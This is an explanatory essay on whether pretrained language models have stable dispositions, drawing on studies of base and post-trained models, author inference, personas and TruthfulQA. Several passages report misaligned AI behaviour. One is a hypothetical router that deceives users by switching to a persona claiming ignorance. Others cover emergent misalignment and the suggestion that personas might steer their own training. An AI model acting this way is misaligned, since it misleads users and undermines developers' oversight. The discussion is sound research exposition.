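# Whether pretrained language models have stable dispositions or only reproduce what a prompt elicits

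## Pretrained models, prompts and dispositions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment that could come next. Developers first train the network on an enormous collection of books, web pages, computer code and forum threads. After this stage, called pretraining, the network can continue almost any kind of text in a matching style. It continues bad text as readily as good, often following false claims with more false claims, abuse with more abuse, and buggy code with more bugs.

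Researchers disagree about whether pretrained language models have stable dispositions. On one view, a pretrained model has no leanings of its own and only reproduces what the prompt (the text it is given to continue) elicits. On another, some tendencies persist when the prompt changes, and they exist before any developer trains the model to be an assistant. The answer matters for every chatbot and coding agent built on a language model, because they all start from a pretrained one. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but a good part of it is about what "stable" and "disposition" mean.

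### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens t₁ to tₙ₋₁, the network outputs a probability p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) for each token in the vocabulary. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. It does this by lowering the sum of −log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) over the training text. Each term is zero when the model gave the actual next token a probability of one, and grows as that probability falls. The sum reflects truth, kindness and working code only to the extent that the training text contains them.

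Predicting the next word is harder than it sounds. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an explainer on chatbot personalities from Understanding AI, gives the example of a mystery novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. A model has to have followed the plot to predict the next word well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the similar example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which nobody can continue reliably without some method of multiplication.

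To turn a model's probabilities into text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the most probable tokens. The model's output becomes part of its context, which is all the text it has before it at that moment, so an early mistake can affect everything that comes after. A claim about what a model does with a prompt is a claim about a distribution of possible outputs, so supporting it takes many samples.

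### Base models and assistants

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. A chatbot would answer the question "What's the capital of France?", but Understanding AI explains that a base model might continue with "What's the capital of Germany? What's the capital of Italy?" because lists of such questions are common in the training text. This continuation is not evidence that the model lacks the answer.

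OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows how GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, responded to an instruction to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four more instructions of the same kind, on gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

Changing the prompt largely fixes this. If the label "User" comes before the question and the label "Assistant" comes after it, the text looks like a transcript in which an answer comes next. The same base model then tends to answer the question, and may go on to write the user's next question as well. The labels change what kind of document the text is, and therefore which speaker the next words probably belong to, without changing the model's weights.

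Few-shot prompting extends this technique by putting several worked examples before the real item. If three lines each pair an English word with its French translation, and a fourth line has only an English word, a French word will most likely follow. The method can also produce a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Askell and colleagues prompted a model with fourteen earlier conversations showing the assistant behaving helpfully.

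Post-training is further training that permanently turns a base model into an assistant. For InstructGPT, the post-trained successor to GPT-3, OpenAI paid people to write good answers to its customers' prompts and to rank several outputs for the same prompt. It trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjusted GPT-3's weights so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. This took less than 2 percent of the computation and data used in pretraining. Yet OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Post-training has grown a great deal since then, and grew substantially during 2025 alone.

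The effects of post-training depend on the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model closed the quotation mark, added some brackets and continued with the technical data at the end of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might. Interpreting an experiment therefore requires knowing the prompt's format as well as the kind of model used.

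Base and post-trained models are hard to compare because a base model may not answer a chat question at all, so a raw difference in answers is little evidence about post-training. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of distress-like language, addresses this with prefilling, in which the experimenters write the first part of the reply and the base and post-trained versions of three model families continue from the same point. A difference that remains under prefilling is better evidence about post-training, though the post-trained versions have still had more training on the chat format.

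### Probes and steering

Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network. As it processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, usually written h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers, such as whether a sentence is true. It has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are fitted to labelled examples and g turns the result into a prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such methods, that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. Later layers may never use it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the fact, or fitting noise. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

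Steering adds a chosen direction v to a model's activations h as it runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by taking the average activation over texts that show some behaviour and subtracting the average over texts that don't. If the output then shifts towards the behaviour, the direction has a causal influence on it, which a probe alone cannot establish. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works on one model or task may fail on another, and that successful steering may act on several features at once, so it does not explain the mechanism. Steering also works on base models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took a direction associated with assistant-like behaviour from two post-trained models and added it to the corresponding base models, which then tended to continue prefilled self-descriptions in the voice of helpful human types.

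### What a disposition is

To call a glass fragile is to say that it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis in this form: an object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case. An object can have a disposition that it never shows, so a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

If the glass is packed in foam, it doesn't break when struck, so on the simple analysis it is not disposed to break, which seems wrong. The philosophers Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird used cases like this one against the analysis. They hold that the glass is as fragile as before and that the packing masks its fragility by blocking the process that leads from the blow to the breaking, without changing the glass itself. Choi and Gundersen reply that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck,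 only disposed to break when struck without packing. Both sides agree about what happens with and without the foam, so the choice between them matters little for language models, and "masking" is the shorter way to describe such cases.

*On Dispositional Masks* points out that the wrapping masks the glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the parcel, so a record of actual events cannot by itself show whether something is masking a disposition. Showing this also requires finding out what would have happened under other conditions.

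The opposite error is to think an object has a disposition it lacks. In an example from David Lewis, a man who hates styrofoam is within earshot of a styrofoam dish and would tear it apart if he heard someone strike it. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it isn't fragile. Philosophers call the man a mimicker because his interference imitates fragility.

Both cases have counterparts in language models. A prompt that opens a courteous customer-service transcript may hide a model's tendency to insult people. A prompt that requests a villain's monologue produces villainous text, which shows almost nothing about what the model would write without such a request. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it can mask a disposition of the network but cannot remove it. Post-training changes the weights, so it could mask or remove a disposition, and the assistant's polite replies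 may look the same either way.

Models are easier to study than glasses in one respect, because a glass can break only once. An experimenter can run the same weights on the same prompt a thousand times, then change one word and run them again. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defines a counterfactual output as one that the model might have generated from a different prompt. The definition uses "might" because sampling is random. For the same reason, where philosophers describe a disposition by what a thing would do, a description of a model's disposition has to include how often the model would do it.

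Manley and Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to M in circumstances C if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where a case is a fully specific situation. On this account, dispositions come in degrees, and a glass protected by packing is still fragile because a blow would break it in plenty of other cases. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is very hard to say how to weigh the cases or compare proportions of them. The same problem arises in practice with prompts. A model might almost never produce insults across a sample of encyclopaedia articles but often do so across a sample of forum threads, and there is no neutral set of prompts that would make either figure its real rate.

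### Three meanings of "stable disposition"

Someone who says that a pretrained model has stable dispositions may be referring only to the network. Its weights stay fixed after training and, together with its design, define one function from prompts to probabilities. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a paper on what in a language model could count as a mind, describes the model this way. It also reports an objection from the philosopher David Chalmers that the model does not change during a conversation, yet its behaviour varies wildly from one context to another. Nobody disputes that a fixed function is stable, but a program that copies out whatever text it receives is stable in the same sense, so this kind of stability does not settle the question. The dispute is about default tendencies and personas.

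A default tendency is behaviour that recurs across many different prompts, none of which asks for it. *EigenBench* (2025), a comparison of the values that chat models express, states the hypothesis as "measurable dispositional tendencies that persist across prompts". A behaviour would support the hypothesis if it appeared at a similar rate in stories, code and forum posts, persisted when the prompts were reworded, and had no cue in the prompt to explain it. If its rate varied so much with wording and genre that no common pattern remained, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

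Marks and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences affect how it predicts a coin flip. They wrote a user's message that offers two tasks, one for heads and one for tails, and breaks off just before the result. One task was among those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers according to Anthropic's earlier tests, and the other was among those it disprefers. The model had to complete the user's message, which never asks for the assistant's preference. In one version, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The post-trained Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across fifty versions, which also swapped the sides of the coin, it put substantially more probability on the preferred outcome, while its base model typically stayed near 50 percent. This is good evidence that the post-trained model has a default tendency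 and that the base model lacks this particular one. It is weak evidence that the base model has no default tendencies, because a test built from an assistant's preferences is unlikely to reveal a base model's.

Coherence between answers is another possible sign of stable dispositions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's outputs fit a single underlying state of belief from which an observer could predict them. Highly capable models fit this description well, but early models did not. Because the comparison is between early and highly capable models, it doesn't show how much of the coherence comes from pretraining.

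A base model may lean toward one sort of answer when the prompt leaves the matter open, simply because that sort is far more common in its training text. A sceptic can, with some reason, call this reproduction too, but the model is then reproducing its training text. Such a default tendency would count against the stronger claim that the model only reproduces what a prompt elicits.

A persona is a speaker or character, with fairly steady traits, whose text the model is producing. Its behaviour can still vary with the situation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends. The person's values stay constant, and persona and situation together predict the behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin ask for "stable, reidentifiable dispositional profiles", and allow that many of the characters a model can play do not meet this standard.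 To test for a persona, an experimenter can establish a character at the start of a context, introduce situations that the opening never mentioned, and check whether the traits hold many pages later.

Traits that disappear when the subject changes would be evidence against a stable persona, as would contradictions that a speaker with a stable persona wouldn't utter. Marks and colleagues report one such contradiction from a post-trained model. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered "No", and then took the answer back. Their best guess is that the model was failing to combine two conflicting pictures of the assistant. The case is easier to explain for readers who doubt that there is any steady character. Chatbots also drift out of character gradually. According to Understanding AI, a reply that departs from the assistant's character becomes part of the context,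 which makes another such reply more likely.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) sets out two views on whether a character of this sort exists at all. Illusionists hold that users project the character onto the text. Realists hold that the character is real if ascribing beliefs and desires to it is the efficient way to predict the conversation. Keeling and Street defend realism as plausible. An experimenter can measure whether the traits persist without taking a side.

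Steady personas and default tendencies can also occur separately. The context contains the character's earlier lines, so a model with no tendencies of its own could keep a character consistent for fifty pages just by continuing those lines well. Another model might show the same tendencies in every text it produces, even though each of its characters becomes inconsistent within a page.

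## How a prompt tells the model who is writing

Several researchers have proposed that a base model uses its prompt as evidence about who is writing. Spelling, vocabulary, subject and quality of argument usually narrow down who wrote an unsigned page, and therefore what the next sentence might be. An astronomer and an astrologer, for example, may begin a sentence about Saturn the same way and finish it very differently. A network that predicts text well should pick up the same cues. On this account, sloppy reasoning in a prompt leads to a sloppy continuation because the likeliest author is now a sloppy writer, even if the network could continue a better writer's text just as well.

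### A sum over possible authors

Let z stand for a type of author. Probability theory gives

p(next | prompt) = Σ_z p(z | prompt) × p(next | z, prompt)

The left side is the probability of a given next piece of text. On the right, p(z | prompt) is the probability that an author of type z is writing, given the prompt, and p(next | z, prompt) is the probability that such an author would continue with that piece. The sum runs over all types and weights each type's prediction by the probability of that type given the prompt.

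Suppose a collection of computer programs has only two types of author. Ninety percent of authors are careful and make a mistake on 2 percent of their lines, and the rest are careless and make a mistake on 20 percent. Each author's mistakes are independent from line to line. Before any line appears, the expected error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 3.8 percent.

Suppose the first line is faulty. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's prior probability by its error rate, which gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for careful authors and 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020 for careless ones. The probability that the author is careless rises from 10 percent to 0.020 / 0.038, or about 53 percent, and the expected error rate on the next line rises to about 11.5 percent. A second faulty line raises the expected error rate to about 18.5 percent.

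| Lines seen so far | Probability that the author is careless | Expected error rate on the next line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3.8% |
| One correct | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Ten correct | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| One faulty | 52.6% | 11.5% |
| Two faulty | 91.7% | 18.5% |

A faulty line is much stronger evidence about the author than a correct one, because careful authors seldom make mistakes and both types write mostly correct lines. It would take eleven or twelve correct lines to cancel one faulty line. The predicted error rate also can't exceed 20 percent, since even the careless author gets four lines out of five right. A network that followed this arithmetic would write more bugs after seeing one, even though it was still just as able to write the line correctly.

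The 3.8 percent in the top row is a default tendency that comes from the mix of authors in the collection. Understanding AI describes a base model as having "no default personality", which is fair if it means that no single author dominates.

The equation holds for any probabilities and any way of sorting authors into types, so it is true whether or not a network computes something like p(z | prompt) internally and uses it. A network might reproduce every figure in the table just by having learned that faulty lines tend to follow faulty lines. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher has to look inside the network or intervene in it. Inferring the author also doesn't always help with prediction, since an open bracket needs closing whoever is writing.

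### Looking for the author inside a network

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, looked for such an internal estimate in a network small enough to check. He made up an encyclopedia in which each article was a string of ten statements. A third of its writers believed one set of statements, A, a third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one writer and didn't state that writer's type. Andreas then trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

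The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but each article by an A or B author is consistent, and so were many of the articles the network generated. Of the generated articles, 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent fitted a B author, and 36 percent fitted only an author who believes everything. A linear probe on the network's running summary at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98 percent of new articles. Perfect accuracy was hardly possible, since an author who believes everything will sometimes open with statements from only one set. Andreas then set the network's starting summary to the average for A authors, and it generated A-type text 89 percent of the time, which showed that the information in the summary affects what the network writes.

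Real text has many more types of author, and nobody could list all their beliefs. Andreas also reviews a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One number in the model's internal state predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92 percent accuracy. Holding that number at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the model wrote praise or complaints. This is a good result on natural text, but it covers only whether a reviewer liked a product, which is a very small part of what a model could represent about an author.

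As evidence about beliefs, Andreas cites a 2021 study in which Li and colleagues examined two pretrained models, BART and T5, on text adventures and simple laboratory protocols. Linear probes recovered the state of the objects in a text with up to 97 percent accuracy, even where the text only implied it. When the researchers edited a model's activations to represent a beaker as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. On goals, he cites an experiment in which true answers became more common when the prompt described a truthful speaker.

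Andreas introduces his argument with samples from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with post-training, so they illustrate the idea but are not evidence about base models. In one, a character called Pat predicts what will happen when a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is a physicist, Pat predicts that both will fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the ball will land first, and the text adds that this is incorrect. Another sample contradicts itself. Its narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but then recalls that she always made it for them in childhood. Andreas suggests treating such mistakes as failures to infer an author's state of mind or to stay consistent with it.

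Human authors write from beliefs they already have, but the author implied by a language model's text also takes shape as the text is sampled. In an example from Andreas, a sentence starts "The best evidence that rutabagas are", and the model randomly samples "sentient", though nothing earlier in the text had settled on that belief. A good continuation then has to draw on what else a person who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe.

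### A test on human conversations

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) applies the formula to much larger models. It uses an integral instead of a sum because z covers a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, which don't come in a short list of types. If pretraining works as the formula suggests, a base model that writes the next turn of a conversation should behave like a random draw from the people who might be speaking. The researchers tested seven base models with 7 to 24 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and their post-trained versions. Each model wrote eight versions of a human speaker's next turn in conversations from five collections.

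If a model's probabilities match those of human writing, it should predict human text about as well as its own. This was nearly true of the base models, but the post-trained versions gave very high probability to their own text and markedly less to human text. Kang and colleagues also used MAUVE, a score that approaches 1 when two collections of text have similar distributions. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit threads and on two collections of chats with AI systems, and the post-trained versions scored well below that. The results were less uniform for the order of conversational moves, such as asking and informing. Over three turns, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B came slightly closer to the human order than its base model did.

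The difference shows in a travel-planning task where the speaker has a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other party opens by asking how they are. The human and the base model both said they were fine, thanks. The post-trained model said in its first reply that it wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Kang and colleagues explain such results by saying that after post-training, the personality part of z no longer depends much on the context, so one personality makes up most of the sum.

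The study is strong evidence that base models cover the range of human speakers better than their post-trained versions do. However, it tests author inference only indirectly, because Kang and colleagues never measure p(z | prompt). A model that had learned only how common each word is would predict its own text and human text equally well, and MAUVE compares whole collections of text, so it doesn't measure whether each line fits its speaker. The prompts also differed. Base models received only the dialogue, while post-trained models received an instruction to simulate the user. A more direct test would keep the subject the same, change only the signs of who is writing, and compare the shift in the output with what Bayes' rule predicts.

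One of their observations fits poorly with the idea that a model identifies the speaker and continues the text as that speaker would. Base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them, and it is hard to get a model to write as someone who lacks knowledge that the model has. A faithful continuation should show the same ignorance as the speaker.

### Simulators, role play and the assistant

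Andreas's hidden variable describes an author. In *Simulators* (2022), Janus applied the idea more widely, to anything that a text can portray. The essay describes GPT as a simulator and the things that appear in its output as simulacra. Some simulacra pursue goals and others do not, just as the same laws of physics govern a person with a plan and a falling rock. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers on AI safety had sorted possible AIs into agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus's new claim was that GPT was none of these, although a prompt could get goal-directed behaviour out of it. *Simulators* adds that GPT is a simulator in so far as it is "inner-aligned", which means that training has produced a network that predicts text and has acquired no other aims.

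In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe conversation with a base model as role play. The model's context holds a short description of a character, some sample dialogue and then the user's words, and the model continues the character's part. The comparison with acting is imperfect, because an actor usually studies one part in advance, while the model keeps many possible characters open at once. Each new line makes some of them less likely.

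Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot told to think of an object need not settle on one, and may just give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Kang and colleagues describe a practical version of the problem. A description with a few traits, such as age and occupation, fits many people, so two runs from the same description may produce different people. Kang and colleagues regard this as the expected result of an underspecified prompt, and recommend that anyone who needs the same person each time put a long life story in the prompt.

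The lack of commitment has limits. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a hidden monologue could write the object down there. A network can also hold a choice before writing it. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which Claude, a post-trained model, had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before Claude wrote any of the new line, and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

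The assistant is an awkward case for the author formula, because early assistant prompts described a kind of AI that hardly existed in the training text. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers left this character badly underspecified and that models fill in the gaps, partly from what people have written about language models. In the formula, p(z | prompt) stays spread over many characters who fit the description. Richard Ngo objected in a reply that human identities start out underspecified too. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and fill in the details later.

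Marks and colleagues extend the account to post-training and call it the persona selection model. Pretraining produces a network that can simulate many personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They give an example of a story continued by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, unaware that he has been seeking it for months. In the continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference, which leaves her chances slim. According to Marks and colleagues, writing this requires a model of what each character wants and believes, and also of the story's implicit author. One plausible ending is weak evidence for this, since stories of office rivalry are common, and Andreas's intervention on his small network is a better test of the general idea. But the story does show that z can have layers, because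 David's words come from both David and the author. This will matter for deciding whether a false line is the character's mistake or the author's.

Marks and colleagues also discuss the view that training acts as evidence about the author. On this view, training a network to give a certain reply raises the probability it assigns to the kinds of character who would have given that reply, much as the faulty line raised the probability of a careless programmer. This would help explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this view somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained networks contain some internal features that their base models lack, though in one study these made up under 1 percent of the total.

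Others question how much the starting probabilities matter. In the discussion of *the void*, Evan Hubinger imagined a network with only a good persona and a bad one. He thought more writing about misaligned AI in the training text might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, but he expected post-training to apply so much more pressure that the shift would hardly matter. Vivek Hebbar worried that training would be "extremely non-Bayesian", in which case comparing it to updating on evidence may not predict its results well.

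### An engine or an agent behind the characters

Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own. In their view, when users push a chatbot into threats or abuse, this shows only that the network can produce unpleasant characters, and none of its characters represents the network's real nature.

Some people picture the network as a shoggoth (a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) that wears the Assistant as a mask and has alien aims of its own. Marks and colleagues place this view at one end of a range and, at the other, the view that the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no aims of its own. A middle view is that the network contains a router, a simple mechanism that chooses among personas and can thereby serve a goal that none of them has.

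Their example of a router involves two imaginary personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the network to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could simulate an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know and Alice never gets the question, but the system as a whole still deceives its users. In the formula, every p(next | z, prompt) then describes an honest speaker, and the deception lies entirely in p(z | prompt), the choice of persona.

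The evidence counts against both extremes, at least for post-trained models. In the coin-flip test, the post-trained Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, even though it was completing the user's words. Marks and colleagues also gave it the opening of a plain document with instructions for producing anthrax, outside the chat format, and it changed the subject every time. A model that only predicted likely text would not behave this way. But a hidden agent isn't needed to explain the behaviour, since the Assistant's traits may simply have carried over into other kinds of text. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly write much as base models do, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden agent that pursues its aims everywhere.

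Goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a persona. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning (training by reward), with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to give goal-directed behaviour more opportunity to arise without a persona. David Krueger, another participant in the discussion of *the void*, suggests that some personas might influence training in their own favour, which would make the simulator view less accurate over time. Both suggestions depend on training that goes beyond predicting a fixed collection of text. For base models, the view of the network as an engine is better supported, and the coin-flip test found no preference in the base model of Sonnet 4.5.

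### Text without a persona

A lot of text has no author in any useful sense. Training data includes server logs, price lists and pages generated by other programs. Andreas acknowledges in a footnote that some training text expresses no particular intention to communicate, and the simulacra that Janus describes need not be people. Marks and colleagues report an example from Claude Opus 4.5, a post-trained model. When a user sent only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, the model replied with the rest of a Python script. That placeholder is common in code that sends text to a language model, so the reply makes sense as the rest of such a file, and imagining a programmer with beliefs and goals would not help explain it.

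We could save the formula by letting z be any hidden fact about where a text came from, such as the type of document or the program that produced it. The mathematics is the same, but the claim becomes much weaker, since hardly anyone would deny that a language model picks up what sort of document it is continuing. The idea of a persona is useful where it predicts behaviour across subjects and formats. Someone who invents statistics in a post about vaccines will probably also invent them in a letter about the moon landings, and knowing the document types does not help to predict this. Beckmann and Butlin make a similar distinction. They allow that a model might have a stable pattern of behaviour that nobody could interpret as a character, but they do not count such a pattern as a persona.

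### What has the disposition

Suppose a base model writes insults whenever an abusive speaker appears in its context. This disposition could belong to the network, the character or the single conversation. Philosophers have discussed much the same candidates when asking where, if anywhere, a language model might have a mind. Beckmann and Butlin describe the position of David Chalmers (2025), who rejects the network, partly because it behaves inconsistently. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a service may send successive turns of one conversation to servers in different parts of the country, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. That leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever machines. Chalmers prefers what he calls the thread, which continues even when a service switches models mid-conversation and the new model takes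 over the transcript.

Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread, because a conversation carries forward more than its transcript. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them when it processes later tokens. A different model cannot use these results and has to compute its own from the transcript. In the rhyming example, a model that took over after "His hunger" would not have the earlier model's plan to end on "rabbit", and might well choose another rhyme.

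They tested whether the stored results also carry a persona, using Qwen 3 32B, a post-trained model, and a conversation that had led it to talk as if it were conscious. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then shifted the stored results for the assistant's earlier words along the Assistant direction, leaving the words unchanged, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The result, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that the network relies partly on an estimate it has already made of who is speaking, rather than working it out afresh from the words.

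The two authors then add two candidates that depend on personas. A mind might last only as long as one persona is active, so a conversation in which the assistant gives way to another character would contain two minds in turn. Alternatively, a mind might be the machinery inside the network that produces a given persona wherever it appears. A user who lost a conversation with a favourite character and coaxed the same character out of a new one would then be talking to the same mind. This second view requires that the network tend to settle into a limited number of distinct characters instead of varying gradually between them. Most of the evidence that it does comes from post-trained models and is strongest for the helpful assistant. The many passing characters of a base model may have no such boundaries.

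Predicting behaviour doesn't require settling the question about minds. It makes sense to attribute a default tendency to the network, and to attribute to the persona a trait that disappears when another character speaks. Sampling many continuations from the same point in a conversation shows what the conversation has settled so far. In a game of twenty questions, it may not have settled which object is the answer. Testing only the characters would miss cases like that of Alice and Bob, because both are honest and the deception shows up only when someone compares the answers about the Olympics with the rest.

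## How models repeat human falsehoods

GPT-3, a base model, once answered that 1241 times 123 is 14,812, when the correct product is 152,643. It also answered that anyone who smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) attribute these mistakes to different causes. GPT-3 got the product wrong because it had not learned enough about multiplication from its training text. The mirror answer matches that text, in which people often write that broken mirrors bring bad luck. Lin and colleagues call it an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has a high probability in the text a model learned from.

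Larger models should make fewer mistakes like the multiplication error and more like the mirror superstition. They predict their training text better, including the parts that contain correct sums. But if people usually answer a question with a falsehood, a better predictor will produce that falsehood more reliably. GPT-3 came in several sizes, and their answers to the mirror question follow this pattern. The smallest, with 350 million weights, produced only "You smash a mirror." In the answer from a version with 6.7 billion weights, the mirror shattered into a million pieces. Only the answer from the largest, with 175 billion, mentioned bad luck. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when performance declines as models get larger.

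### The TruthfulQA test

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories that include health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They counted an answer as true only if it was literally true of the real world. "I have no comment" also counted as true, since it asserts nothing false, so they separately scored whether each answer was informative. For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested time of two minutes per question. This person's answers were true 94 percent of the time and both true and informative 87 percent of the time.

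The researchers tested the base models GPT-3, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo/J (an openly available family similar to GPT-3), as well as UnifiedQA, which had further training on answering questions. The default prompt for the base models was a short series of unrelated trivia questions with sensible answers. The researchers also tried other prompts on the largest GPT-3. They graded the models' answers themselves, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them.

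| GPT-3 version and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights, default | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion, default | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion, default | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion, default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, no prompt | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| 175 billion, chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| 175 billion, blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
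| 175 billion, helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

With the default prompt, the share of true answers fell from 37 percent in the smallest GPT-3 to 20 percent in the largest. In GPT-Neo/J, it fell from 44 to 27 percent. But many of the small models' true answers were empty, like the reply about the mirror. The share that was both true and informative rose slightly with size in GPT-3, from 14 to 18 percent. So the larger models mostly gave false answers where the smaller ones had given empty ones, rather than losing correct answers that the smaller ones could give.

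Models benefit less from uninformative answers in a multiple-choice version of the test, because the researchers only compare the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten true and false answers. Larger models did worse on this version too, and none did significantly better than guessing.

The helpful prompt introduces a Professor Smith, who is instructed to take each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It nearly tripled the share of true answers, but most of the gain came from the model declining to answer. The harmful prompt, which contains three answers from a conspiracy theorist, cut the share of true answers to 12.5 percent. Asked which great investments carry no risk at all, GPT-3 replied that it had no comment under the helpful prompt and recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies under the harmful one.

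The prompt therefore had a large effect on how often GPT-3 stated falsehoods. But even without a request for myths, about half or more of its answers were false, whether it was given the chat prompt, the blog-post prompt or no prompt. This makes repeating misconceptions a good candidate for a default tendency.

One reason for doubt is that the question itself can be a cue. GPT-3 answered that foxes should not eat grapes "Because they are too sour", which is a reasonable continuation if the page is about Aesop's fables. Likewise, if a model infers what sort of author is writing, a question about smashed mirrors may suggest that the page is about superstitions. But the models still did poorly when Lin and colleagues left out fiction, proverbs and myths and looked only at practical categories such as law, where fables can't explain the false answers.

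### Did the decline with size hold up?

Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. An obvious objection is that discarding questions GPT-3 consistently got right lowers its score, so the result is weak evidence of how it compares with other models.

Results on the untested questions partly support this. Lin and colleagues also gave each answer a truth score between 0 and 1. On these 380 questions, GPT-3's average score fell from 0.38 to 0.32 to 0.26 across the three smallest models, then rose to 0.28 for the largest. On all 817 questions, it fell with each increase in size. The filtering made the largest model look worse than it was, although it still scored well below the smallest. The untested questions aren't fully independent either, because their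 writers had already learned what sort of question GPT-3 got wrong.

Two results suggest that the misconceptions, rather than confusing wording, caused the larger models' failures. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 had said that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question was about mops, it said they can be used to clean floors. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these altered questions. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference to the scores.

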